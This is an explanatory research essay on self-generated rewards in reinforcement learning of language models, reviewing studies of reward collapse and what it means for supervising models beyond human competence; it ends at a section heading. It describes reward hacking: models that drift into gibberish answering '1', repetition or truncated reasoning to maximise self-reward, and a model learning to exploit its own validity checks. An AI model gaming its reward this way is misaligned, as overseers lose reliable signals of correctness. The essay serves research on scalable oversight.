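# What self-reward collapse implies for supervising AI models beyond human competence

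## Self-generated rewards, their collapse, and why overseers care

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. It learns to do this by predicting enormous amounts of existing text. Developers then usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This score is called the reward.

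At present, people and automatic checkers supply most of the reward used to train AI models. People compare or grade answers, and developers often train a second model to predict those grades, since human raters are too slow to score every attempt. Automatic checkers compare a final answer with an answer key or run code against tests. Both methods depend on a judge that can tell a good answer from a bad one, which becomes a problem as models improve. A rater cannot rank two proofs if she can follow neither, and an answer key covers only questions that somebody has already answered. The general problem of supervising a system on tasks where it outperforms every available judge is called scalable oversight.

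A self-reward, also called an "intrinsic reward", is a training reward that depends only on the model's own outputs or probabilities, for example on how many of its answers to a question agree, or on how confident it was while writing them. It needs no rater or answer key, so in principle a developer could use it on a question nobody can answer. In 2025 several groups showed that it could raise a model's accuracy. But if training goes on long enough, the self-reward often keeps climbing while accuracy falls, sometimes to almost zero, and the model ends up confident in wrong answers. This failure is called reward collapse. Researchers disagree about whether it is a defect of present training setups or a sign that a model's own signals cannot replace outside knowledge.

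### When a check is cheap, costly or unavailable

How much the dispute matters for a given task depends on what an outside check would cost.

Some tasks can be checked easily by external verifiers, whose verdicts do not depend on the model. Arithmetic has answer keys, programs can be run against tests, and a proof assistant (software that verifies each step of a formal proof) can check proofs. For these tasks, self-reward is a convenience that saves people the labour of writing answer keys. If a run goes wrong, an external verifier can reveal the problem, and the developer has lost only some computing time.

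Other tasks have competent judges, but their time is expensive. A specialist can read a scan, and a referee can work through a long proof over several weeks. Reinforcement learning, however, requires a great many judgments. A typical setup samples 32 answers to one question to make one small adjustment to the model. If an expert needs an hour per answer, judging a single question takes most of a working week, and training uses thousands of questions. The overseer can therefore check only a sample of the answers and must get the rest of the reward from another source.

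For other tasks, nobody can check the answer at all, or at least not in time for it to be useful. For example, nobody can check now whether a policy will do more good than harm over thirty years. Nor can anyone check a scientific argument that no living specialist can follow until someone runs the experiment that settles it. Tasks can move from one case to another. Once somebody translates a mathematical claim into a formal language, for instance, a proof assistant can check a proof of it in place of a referee. But an overseer who must train a model now can use only the judges already available.

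People who care about oversight are mostly interested in self-reward for questions with no answer key. Most of the experiments use questions that have one, because researchers need gold labels (answers known to be correct) to measure whether accuracy rose or fell. They usually withhold the gold labels from training and use them only to grade the result. A model's results on competition mathematics therefore serve as a stand-in for what would happen on questions with no answer key, and they could overstate or understate how well self-reward would work there.

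### Rewards a model can generate for itself

Call the question $x$ and an answer $y$, and let $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives that answer. A training step samples $k$ complete answers to the same question, each with its reasoning. These are called rollouts. Each rollout $y_i$ receives a reward $R_i$, and the procedure moves the weights in the direction

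$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[R_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j\Big]\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

The bracket is the rollout's reward minus the average reward of the other rollouts. The step makes the rollout more probable if the bracket is positive and less probable if it is negative. Under this rule, which has several variants, the model learns nothing from a question when all the rollouts earn the same reward, because every bracket is zero. The formula also has no term for whether an answer is true, so $R_i$ could come from a gold label, a vote or a coin toss and the update would be calculated the same way.

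The majority-vote reward fills it by comparing the rollouts with each other. Let $a_i$ be the final answer of rollout $i$. Then

$$R_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_i \text{ is the most common of } a_1,\dots,a_k\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The most common answer serves as a pseudo-label, meaning that training treats it as correct though nobody has checked it. Mistakes can lead to many different answers, while sound derivations often lead to the same one, so the most common of 32 answers tends to be right more often than a single answer picked at random. When it is, training can try to use the extra information in the vote to improve single attempts.

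Certainty rewards ignore the other rollouts and look at the probabilities inside each one. Let $p_t$ be the model's distribution over its vocabulary at token $t$ of a rollout with $T_i$ tokens. The entropy $H(p_t)=-\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$ is near zero when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token, and large when it spreads the probability widely. Entropy minimisation uses the reward

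$$R_i=-\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}H(p_t).$$

A close relative, self-certainty, measures how far each $p_t$ lies from the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability:

$$R_i=\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p_t).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Both rewards rise as the model's predictions become more confident. They can still rank rollouts differently, because the second weights every token in the vocabulary equally and so depends heavily on how small the probabilities of unlikely tokens are.

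An example shows what these rewards do. A car drives to a town at 30 km/h and returns by the same road at 60 km/h. What is its average speed? The answer is 40, because the slow leg takes twice as long as the fast one, but 45 is the tempting reply. Suppose a model answers eight times, with the results below. (The numbers are invented, and the certainty reward is the entropy version.)

| Rollout | Final answer | Reward from an answer key | Majority-vote reward | Certainty reward |
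|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 0 | 1 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 45 | 0 | 1 | −0.22 |
| 3 | 45 | 0 | 1 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 45 | 0 | 1 | −0.28 |
| 5 | 45 | 0 | 1 | −0.30 |
| 6 | 40 | 1 | 0 | −0.18 |
| 7 | 40 | 1 | 0 | −0.45 |
| 8 | 50 | 0 | 0 | −0.60 |

With an answer key, the bracket in the update is 6/7 for each of the two correct rollouts and −2/7 for each of the others, so the model shifts toward 40. With the majority vote, the bracket is 3/7 for each of the five wrong rollouts that agree and −5/7 for each of the other three, so the update pushes down the two correct rollouts as strongly as the one that answered 50.

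The certainty reward is less crude. Rollout 6, which is correct, gets the highest reward because the model wrote it with high certainty. Rollout 7 is also correct but scores below the average of −0.31, so the two roughly cancel. Adding up the brackets for each answer gives about +0.34 for 45, −0.01 for 40 and −0.33 for 50. The certainty reward therefore also moves the model toward 45, but in a different way.

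At the next step the model will probably say 45 more often, so the vote will be more lopsided and the average majority-vote reward will be higher, but accuracy will be lower. Papers call this movement of probability toward already favoured answers sharpening. According to a proof in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025), a majority-vote reward continues sharpening until the favoured answer has probability 1, whether or not it is correct. If five of the eight rollouts had said 40, the same reward would have taught the model the right answer.

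### Early gains and the collapse run

Through 2025 the results looked good. In April, Zuo and colleagues introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which applies the majority-vote reward directly to a test's unlabelled questions. Zhao and colleagues then introduced Intuitor, which trains models on self-certainty alone. Other groups minimised entropy, which researchers had already done in 2021 to adapt classifiers to unlabelled test data. All of them reported higher accuracy without using any labels in training.

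Sheikh Shafayat, Fahim Tajwar and colleagues tested how long this could continue. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model already specialised in mathematics. They trained it with the majority-vote reward, using 32 rollouts per question and the update rule given above, with a penalty in the reward for drifting too far from the starting model. For comparison, they trained the same model with gold labels. They ran both kinds of training on three problem sets: MATH-12K; the AIME (a hard American competition for school students) from 1983 to 2023; and DAPO, a large and more difficult set. They then measured accuracy on competition problems not used in training, from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the AMC, averaging over 32 attempts per problem.

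On MATH-12K, the model gained about as much from its own votes as from the gold labels. On the old AIME problems, it did as well or better with its own votes over ten passes through the data. On DAPO, training on votes also rivalled training on gold labels early in the run. As accuracy rose, so did the quality of the votes, which gave the model better feedback for the next round. Up to this point, self-reward seemed to work as hoped.

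Then, on DAPO, accuracy fell suddenly on all three tests, while the run with gold labels kept improving steadily. The self-reward did not fall, and the rollouts agreed with each other more than ever. The penalty for drifting from the starting model rose sharply at the same time, which shows how far the weights had moved. When Shafayat and colleagues examined the model's outputs after 1,200 training steps, it was answering every question with a string of incoherent tokens followed by the final answer 1.

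If all 32 rollouts answer 1, the majority answer is 1, and each rollout earns the full reward whatever the question was. The gibberish fits too, since the majority vote looks only at the final answer. But the model would have earned the same reward by agreeing on a different answer for each question, so this doesn't explain why it settled on one answer for all of them. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a long stream of new questions favors a simple rule that works on every question, and that on hard questions it is easier for the model to abandon what it learned in pretraining than to solve the task. Their test-time runs support the first suggestion. When they trained the model on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it again settled on a single response to nearly every problem, but the response differed between problems and accuracy stayed high. Once the rollouts for each problem agreed,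 the brackets in the update were zero and training no longer changed the model.

So a model that fully agrees with itself gets the same reward whether it remains useful or becomes useless. The collapse was not limited to one model. Qwen3-14B-Base, which is twice the size and had no special training in reasoning, stayed stable on MATH-12K, gave mixed results on the AIME problems and collapsed on DAPO.

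A certainty reward would have given that gibberish a low score, because random tokens come from spread-out distributions, but later experiments suggest that this does not make it safer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compared self-certainty with majority voting under prolonged training on mathematics and science questions, and self-certainty collapsed in every setting. Majority voting did better, but only for a small mathematics-specialised model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which improved on both subjects. Qwen2.5-3B, a general model, gained for a while on science, then collapsed after 500 steps as its answers converged on a single output. These models are far smaller than the ones whose supervision is a concern, and a larger model might hold out for longer. The early gains of 2025 were real, but in most of these settings they did not last.

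The researchers discovered the collapse by grading the model against answer keys as it trained. This should worry overseers, because on a task that nobody can check, the same run would have shown only a reward rising smoothly toward its maximum, as a successful run would. Any reader would notice a model that answers 1 to everything, but it is harder to catch one that always answers the car question with 45 instead of 40 and gives a plausible derivation. On a question beyond human competence, there may be no one who knows the correct answer.

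Researchers agree that these runs collapsed but disagree about the cause. One view is that the signal is the limit. On this view, agreement and confidence can only reinforce what a model already favours, so where the favoured answer is wrong, further training would entrench the error, and only outside information could correct it. A second view is that the training setup is at fault, especially letting the model rewrite its own pseudo-labels at every step. Supporters can point to the stable runs that Shafayat and colleagues obtained with labels from a frozen copy of the model, or to *Co-rewarding*, which reports stable training with a slowly updated teacher and, in several cases, results that match or beat those from gold labels. A third view is that a capable model often already represents the right answer but fails to report it. The task would then be to draw the answer out without labels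 (unsupervised elicitation), and collapse would show only that majority votes and confidence are poor tools for doing so.

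## The view that the limit lies in the signal

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, make the most developed case that no training setup will fix self-reward. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which an answer key or a program can check.) They state mathematically the claim that self-reward only amplifies what a model already favours, then test it in training runs. Some of them, including the project lead, Yuxin Zuo, had built the method they criticise, test-time training on majority votes, which Zuo introduced a year earlier.

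### What one update does to a vote

Take one question $x$, and let $p$ be the probability that the current model $\pi_k$ gives the majority answer. A training step should raise the reward without changing the model too much at once. He and colleagues describe the ideal outcome of a step as the distribution $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,R(y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k).$$

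Here $R(y)$ is the majority-vote reward, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the current model. Setting the derivative for each rollout to zero, while keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1, gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_k(y\mid x)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The factor $e^{R(y)/\beta}$ equals $e^{1/\beta}$ for rollouts with the majority answer and 1 for all the others. Dividing the new probability of the majority answer by the new probability of everything else cancels $Z$:

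$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

So each step, at its optimum, multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether that answer is right or wrong.

Suppose $\beta=1$, so the factor is about 2.72. Suppose also that the model gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time, and various other wrong answers the remaining 25%.

| | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | Other answers |
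|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| After 1 step | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| After 2 steps | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| After 3 steps | 93% | 4% | 3% |

A gap of five percentage points determines the outcome. The update scales the right answer and the stray ones by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays at 35 to 25.

Real steps are smaller, because each gradient update moves the model only part of the way to the optimum before training samples again. He and colleagues trained a model on single mathematics problems, sampling 1,024 rollouts at every step so that chance had almost no effect on the vote. On one problem, the most common answer started with 6.6% of the rollouts, with the rest spread over many other answers. Its share rose to 18.5% after ten steps and 99% after fifty. Three other problems followed the same pattern.

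Theorem 1 of the paper extends this to a whole run, assuming that the majority answer never changes during training and that every step raises its probability. Under those conditions $p$ tends to 1, and the model ends up always giving that answer. It keeps its original preferences among the lines of reasoning that lead to that answer and drops those that lead to others. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* proves the same result. He and colleagues add that if every step reached its optimum, the remaining probability of other answers would eventually shrink by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ per step. Their proof also assumes, though the theorem does not state it, that each step covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to its optimum. Without that condition, $p$ could rise at every step and still level off at, say, 70%.

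The assumption that the majority never changes is safe with 1,024 rollouts but much less so with eight, the number He and colleagues use in most of their runs. In the example above, if the stray answers are too scattered to win a vote, then with eight rollouts the wrong answer wins outright about 49% of the time and the right answer about 36%, with ties making up the rest. Which answer gets ahead early in training on a close question is therefore partly random, and sharpening then locks it in. Over many questions the initial favourite still wins more often, so the argument holds as a tendency.

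The penalty in the formula also resets at each step, because it measures drift from the current model. If it measured drift from the original model throughout, the odds could grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ only once, and the wrong answer in the example would stop at 64%. The model becomes certain in the limit only if the reference moves with it or the penalty is negligible.

He and colleagues prove convergence only for the majority vote. For other self-rewards, they sketch an argument that if a reward is higher for answers the model is already more likely to give, each update raises those answers' probability and so preserves their advantage. They concede that self-certainty does not fit this pattern, since an improbable rollout can also score highly, and argue only that this reward favours peaked distributions.

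### What the training runs found

The main experiments use Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small general model, and DAPO-17k, about 17,000 mathematics problems on which Shafayat and colleagues' model collapsed. Each step draws eight rollouts for each of 64 questions, so one pass through the data takes about 265 steps. He and colleagues measured accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. Training on the majority vote matched training on gold labels early on and sometimes beat it, but ended in the same kind of collapse.

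Badly chosen settings might explain the collapse, so the researchers varied four settings, one at a time, for five self-rewards. The majority vote, self-certainty and entropy minimisation are already familiar. The other two use only the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote. The "probability" reward multiplies them, and "trajectory-level entropy" averages their logarithms. The sweeps for the majority vote gave the following results.

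| Setting | Values | Effect on majority-vote training |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature (higher means more varied answers) | 0.6 to 1.2 | Low values made the pseudo-labels unstable; 1.2 held out longer but peaked lower |
| Mini-batch size (smaller means more updates before fresh sampling) | 1 to 64 | Size 1 collapsed within 20 steps; 64 was the most stable |
| Penalty for leaving the starting model | none, or β = 0.005 | The penalty delayed collapse by about 40 steps |
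| Rollouts per question | 4 to 32 | 32 collapsed within 180 steps and 16 within 220; 4 and 8 lasted the full pass |

The rollout result is hard to explain if the votes are merely noisy. More rollouts make the majority answer a more reliable guess, yet training collapsed sooner. He and colleagues attribute this to the stronger signal from a larger vote. More rollouts also make the vote steadier, so it pushes the model the same way on a given question every time, as Theorem 1 requires.

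They then combined the most stable settings and kept training. Collapse came at around 1,000 steps, roughly four passes through the data. They take this as a sign that the pattern "may reflect a fundamental limitation rather than an engineering problem", and they drop the "may" in the conclusion of the paper's longer version.

The sweeps don't support a conclusion that strong. Engineering delayed the collapse from step 20 to step 1,000, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that the model's initial knowledge, rather than engineering, determines the timing. The only penalty tested was also very weak. According to the theorem, β = 0.005 would let the odds of the majority answer grow by a factor of $e^{200}$, so the run provides little evidence about what a strong penalty would do. And all four settings rewrote the pseudo-labels at every step, which is the main cause of collapse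 on the rival view.

Self-certainty was a partial exception. It barely responded to the mini-batch size or the number of rollouts, and it neither collapsed nor improved much within one pass. It did collapse under longer training in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, so one pass was probably too short to show the collapse.

He and colleagues also picked 25 problems at random from a standard mathematics set and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each one separately for 100 rounds, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. They tracked the model's greedy answer, the one it gives when it always takes the most probable next token. On 22 of the problems, training only made the model more confident in its initial answer, right or wrong. On the other three, the answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

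In two of those three cases the model improved. The rollout with the highest reward was usually correct even though the greedy answer was wrong, and training pulled the model toward that rollout. In the third case, where the model got worse, the highest-reward rollout alternated between right and wrong. A model can thus favour one answer by one measure and a different answer by another, and training on a self-reward can use that difference. This leaves a little more room for correction than "amplifying what the model favours" suggests, though only three answers changed in this sample, one of them for the worse.

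### Three ways of failing

The five rewards did not fail alike. He and colleagues describe three patterns.

Majority voting and self-certainty decayed slowly and did not collapse within one pass. The paper attributes this to two differences from directly maximising probability. The vote depends only on final answers, so it does not act on the wording of the reasoning, and self-certainty puts less pressure on the model.

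The probability reward drove the model toward very short answers. The reward multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, and each is below 1, so every additional token lowers it. If every token had probability 0.9, an answer of 10 tokens would score about 0.35 and an answer of 100 tokens about 0.00003. The model can therefore raise its reward greatly by leaving out the reasoning.

The two entropy rewards led to repetition. Both average over tokens, so a model can improve its score by adding text that is easy to predict, such as a phrase it has just written several times. For example, if the tokens in a 500-token solution have an average log-probability of −0.30, adding 1,000 repeated tokens at −0.01 each raises the average to about −0.11 without changing the mathematics.

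The brevity looks specific to one formula. He and colleagues suggest that dividing by length would probably reduce it. If every failure were specific to its formula, the view that the limit lies in the signal would be hard to defend, because someone might eventually write a formula with no such loophole.

### The same rewards on code

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the pattern extends beyond mathematics. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model fine-tuned on the reasoning of a much larger one, on 6,753 programming problems. They compared ordinary training, in which test cases decide the reward, with four certainty rewards, each averaged over length. They did not test the majority vote, because programs that look different can do the same thing, and checking whether they do generally requires running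 them.

The early gains appeared again. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, accuracy under the entropy reward peaked at 16.6% after 30 steps, while the model trained on test cases was at 15.4% after 100. Accuracy then levelled off or declined under every certainty reward, and fell to 9.3% by step 200 under self-certainty. Average answers shrank from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer, words associated with reasoning became rarer, and repetition increased. The model trained on test cases still wrote answers of about 5,300 tokens.

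Length-averaged rewards also produced very short answers, which weakens the idea that averaging would fix the problem. In a further set of runs, whether answers became short or long depended on the number of rollouts. With 8 or 12 rollouts, training on the entropy reward ended with answers under 1,400 tokens. With 16, it ended with answers near 8,100 tokens, close to the maximum that Jin and colleagues allowed. Trajectory-level entropy and a reward for the gap between the two likeliest tokens showed the same split. But the main comparison also used 16 rollouts, and there the same three rewards had produced short answers by step 100, so the direction may be unstable even within one setting. The model's output became almost deterministic in both directions. The change in answer length therefore depends partly on the reward formula and setup, while the loss of variety recurs as the reward rises.

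Jin and colleagues also checked whether certainty still distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones after about 100 steps. Self-certainty training had raised the scores of both, and the gap between them was smaller than in the model trained on test cases. This is the study's best evidence for a limit in the signal, because training on confidence makes the score less informative about correctness.

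The damage sometimes persisted after the reward was replaced. When Jin and colleagues switched a model from self-certainty to test-case rewards after 50 steps, it reached 15.1% within 40 more steps, about as good as training on test cases from the start. When they switched after 105 steps, it reached only 12.0%. But a model trained on the entropy reward for 105 steps recovered to 14.8%, so a late switch can sometimes repair the damage.

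The code results confirm the rise and fall, but the fall was mild. Most code runs lasted no more than 200 steps and ended a few points below their peak, whereas the mathematics runs often ended near zero. The code problems were also self-contained exercises with short specifications, unlike programming work in large codebases, where test cases are scarce.

### From one question to a whole model

Theorem 1 and the thousand-step run support each other less than they appear to. If training sharpened every question toward the answer the model favoured at the start, accuracy would rise to the rate at which the starting model's majority vote is right, which is usually somewhat higher than the accuracy of a single attempt, and then level off. Accuracy can fall to nearly zero only if the majority answer switches from right to wrong on many questions, and the theorem assumes this doesn't happen. When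 Shafayat and colleagues' model began answering 1 to every question, its majority answer had changed on almost all of them.

The theorem therefore explains the early gains and the confident errors on particular questions, but not the crash. A likely cause of the crash is that all the questions share one set of weights, so an update made for one question changes the answers to others. The theorem covers only a single question, so it leaves out this effect, which He and colleagues observed themselves.

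One of their checks points the same way. They sampled eight rollouts for each of 1,024 questions, computed the votes once, and then made 1,024 updates using those fixed rewards. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum, and accuracy on all three competition tests dropped to zero. He and colleagues offer this as proof that training can reach the optimum in their formula. But the pseudo-labels were never recomputed, so they could not get worse, and the model still lost its ability. They report no run with gold labels under the same settings, so the result cannot show whether the labels or the repeated updates caused the collapse.

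Another result from He and colleagues conflicts with the strict reading of the theorem in the opposite direction. If training on votes only sharpened the model's answers to each question, it could never beat the starting model's majority vote. They trained two mathematics models on the 30 unlabelled problems of AIME 2024 and compared a single attempt after training with a vote of 1,024 attempts before training.

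| Model | Vote of 1,024 attempts before training | Single attempt after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.3% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8% | 68.1% |

The trained models beat the supposed ceiling by about 12 and 17 points. Whether that counts as new knowledge is a separate dispute, but it means that some majority answers changed from wrong to right. The theorem treats each question alone, so it misses such gains as well as losses. These runs are short by the standards of large-scale training and use very few problems, so they do not contradict the finding that long runs on large sets collapse.

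Model size is the other weakness. The sweeps used a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and the largest that He and colleagues trained has about eight billion. In their direct comparison of sizes, the smaller models stayed stable longer. Under the majority-vote reward, Qwen3-1.7B outlasted Qwen3-4B, and in a family of mathematics-trained Llama models the 3-billion version outlasted the 8-billion one by about 40 steps. They suggest that larger models fit noisy pseudo-labels faster. But in another of their comparisons, Qwen3-8B-Base lasted 383 steps and Qwen3-1.7B-Base lasted 280, so size alone does not determine how long a model stays stable. On code, Jin and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model declined much like their smallest one, while a 4-billion-parameter model declined less uniformly.

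Prior training mattered at least as much. Under the majority-vote reward, Qwen2.5-1.5B had collapsed by step 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model of the same size fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning, lasted the whole run, and more than 80% of its rewards matched what gold labels would have given. It later lost accuracy under certainty rewards on code. All the Llama models collapsed, the untuned 8-billion-parameter one by step 40. These results support He and colleagues' claim that what a model knows at the start governs how long self-reward helps. They also make it harder to extrapolate to much more capable models, which might favour the right answer on nearly every question in a problem set like DAPO but be in the same position as the 1.7-billion-parameter model on questions at the edge of their ability.

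He and colleagues end by recommending rewards from outside the model, but the reward in their example still depends on the model's own judgment. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression reaching a target number. The model wrote an expression and then, in response to a separate prompt, judged whether it was valid, and that judgment served as the reward. Around step 200 the judgments became less accurate as the model learned to exploit its own checking, but their accuracy recovered, and the share of truly correct expressions kept rising. Both models finished well ahead of the same models trained on trajectory-level entropy.

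The paper classes this as an external reward because checking an expression is much easier than finding one, but the verdict came from the model, which makes it a self-reward. The run lasted about 600 steps without collapsing. The best majority-vote run lasted 1,000, so this one may have been too short to show a collapse. If the result holds over longer runs, the ceiling applies to rewards for agreement and confidence, and a model that checks better than it writes could use its own verdicts to improve. Checking is easy in Countdown, since anyone can do the arithmetic. For a proof that no human can follow, the overseer would need to know that the model checks better than it writes, and would have no answer key to test this.

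## The view that collapse comes from the training setup

The case that the training setup, rather than the signal, causes collapse combines work by researchers who were studying different problems. No single paper makes the whole case, and few of these researchers would accept all of it. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) describe the central mechanism in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, but they present their results as "a criterion rather than a guarantee" and expect self-reward to fail wherever a model makes the same kind of mistake on many questions. He and colleagues ran some of the best supporting experiments but reject the conclusion. Other groups changed one part of the procedure and found that runs that had previously collapsed stayed stable.

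On this view, a majority vote is good enough to learn from, and runs collapse because training lets the model change its own labels at every step and gives a narrow majority as much weight as a large one.

### How wrong labels can cancel

Theorem 1 covers one question in isolation. Real training adds up the updates for many questions and applies the total to a single set of weights. Suppose the car question, with its wrong vote for 45, is one of 256 questions in a step. Its own update pushes the model toward 45, while the other 255 push it in directions set by their own votes. Wilson and colleagues found that nearly all of the change in a model's output on a question came from the other questions in the batch. The question's own update accounted for between 0.09% and 0.38% of the change in two Qwen3 models, with 64 to 128 questions per step, and 0.83% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with 64.

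So wrong labels matter mainly when they have something in common. Scattered errors, such as averaging two speeds on one question and dropping a minus sign on another, push the model in unrelated directions and tend to cancel. Shared errors, such as preferring short answers on every question or applying the same misconception to hundreds of them, add up.

To make this exact, Wilson and colleagues take one batch of answers and compare the update that majority votes would produce with the one that gold labels would produce:

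$$G_{\text{vote}}=(1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}}+E_\perp .$$

The shrinkage, $\beta$, is the fraction of the gold update missing from the vote's update. It shortens the step, much as a lower learning rate would. The term $E_\perp$ is at right angles to the gold update and moves the model somewhere that gold labels would not. Its length divided by the length of the gold update is the misdirection, $R_\perp$.

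Misdirection depends on how vectors add. Take $B$ vectors with typical (root-mean-square) length $s$. Let $\rho$ be their average alignment, which is roughly the average cosine of the angle between two of them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, −1 if they are opposed. Multiplying out the square of the sum gives

$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{B}v_i\Big\|^2=B\,s^2\,\big(1+(B-1)\rho\big).$$

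When $\rho$ is zero, the length of the sum grows with the square root of $B$, like a random walk's typical distance from its starting point. When $\rho$ is even slightly positive, it eventually grows in proportion to $B$.

Proposition 2 applies this formula once to the errors and once to the gold gradients. Let $\varepsilon$ be the fraction of the $B$ questions whose majority answer is wrong. Let $s_e$ and $\rho_e$ be the typical length and alignment of the errors, counting only the part at right angles to the gold update, and let $s_g$ and $\rho_g$ be the same quantities for the gold gradients of single questions. Dividing one sum by the other gives

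$$R_\perp^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong, errors and gold gradients have the same typical length, and the gold alignment is 0.02. The misdirection then depends on the batch size.

| Questions per update | Scattered errors (alignment 0) | Shared errors (alignment 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
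| 64 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 1,024 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

Misdirection approaches zero as the batch grows if the errors are scattered, but it never falls below 0.3 if they are shared. The error rate matters less than one might expect. If 60% of the labels were wrong but the errors were scattered, misdirection at 256 questions would be 0.31, still lower than if 30% were wrong and the errors were shared.

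A misdirection of 0.3 turns the update by about 17 degrees if there is no shrinkage. One such step does little harm, but a shared error is dangerous because it can push the same way step after step.

The top row of the table also applies to the early evidence. The runs that collapsed on DAPO in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used 16 questions per step. At that size, even scattered errors have little chance to cancel. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the common direction in gold gradients outweighs the question-specific part only above roughly 37 to 66 questions, depending on the model.

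### What the gradients looked like

Wilson and colleagues tested the idea on five Qwen and Llama models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. They sampled 16 answers to each of several hundred mathematics questions, computed the gradient for each answer and compressed it to 65,536 numbers. An update is a weighted sum of these gradients, and the reward sets only the weights in that sum, so the researchers could calculate the update that any reward would have produced from the same answers.

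A perfect match with the gold update is the wrong standard, because gold updates do not match each other. When the researchers split the questions into two halves and computed a gold update from each, the cosine between the two ranged from 0.37 to 0.84 depending on the model. They then compared the majority-vote update from one half with the gold update from the other. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base the cosine was 0.834, against 0.842 for gold with gold. The largest gap was for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at 0.399 against 0.438. After correcting for the noise that comes from having a limited number of questions, they estimated the cosine between the average majority-vote update and the average gold update. It lay between 0.997 and 1.013 on every model, with 1 inside each confidence interval. (A true cosine cannot exceed 1, but an estimate can.)

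The errors looked random. In Qwen3-4B-Base, gold gradients for questions with a correct majority had an average alignment of 0.022, while the majority-vote errors had 0.0004, about the same as a random reward. In that model's first training batch, the combined update still raised the expected gold reward on 82% of the 76 questions with a wrong majority answer.

The clearest test deliberately corrupted gold labels in two ways. One version flipped each label independently with the same probability. The other flipped the same share of labels by a rule, marking the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. All these results are for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

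| Reward | Rewards that differ from gold | Noise-corrected cosine with gold |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Gold labels, random flips | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Gold labels, flips by the length rule | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Gold labels, flips by the length rule | 31.4% | −0.129 |

The random flips are harmless because they only shrink the gold update. If each reward $r$ flips with probability $\varepsilon$, its expected value becomes $(1-2\varepsilon)r+\varepsilon$. The constant $\varepsilon$ disappears when the update subtracts the average reward, which leaves the gold update at $1-2\varepsilon$ times its original size. With 20% of labels flipped, training would move in the right direction at 60% of the speed. The length rule produces the same number of wrong labels, but the errors all favour short answers, and when 31% of labels are wrong, the update points away from the gold update.

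This also suggests why certainty rewards do worse than votes in long runs. Self-certainty favours confident answers on every question, which gives the whole batch a shared direction. The noise-corrected cosine for self-certainty was 0.902 on Qwen3-1.7B-Base but only 0.536 on Qwen2.5-7B. Controlling for answer length raised both to about 0.96, but lowered the cosines on the two Llama models from 0.86 and 0.88 to 0.79 and 0.76.

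These comparisons leave out the questions on which gold labels produce no update. Gold labels produce an update only when the 16 answers include both right and wrong ones, which was true for 164 of the 256 questions in the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base. On the other 92, the answers were either all right or all wrong. If they were all right, the vote is unanimous and also produces no update, but if they were all wrong, the vote can still favour one of them and train the model toward it.

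When Wilson and colleagues put the missing questions back, the noise-corrected cosine barely changed, at 0.985. But the majority-vote update grew from 1.14 to 1.62 times the length of the gold update, and misdirection at that batch size rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The extra length comes entirely from questions the model got wrong every time, which are the ones an overseer would most want help with. The near-perfect cosine means these errors were still scattered, so a larger batch would have averaged them out, but it doesn't mean they were small.

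### Small training sets and wrong majorities

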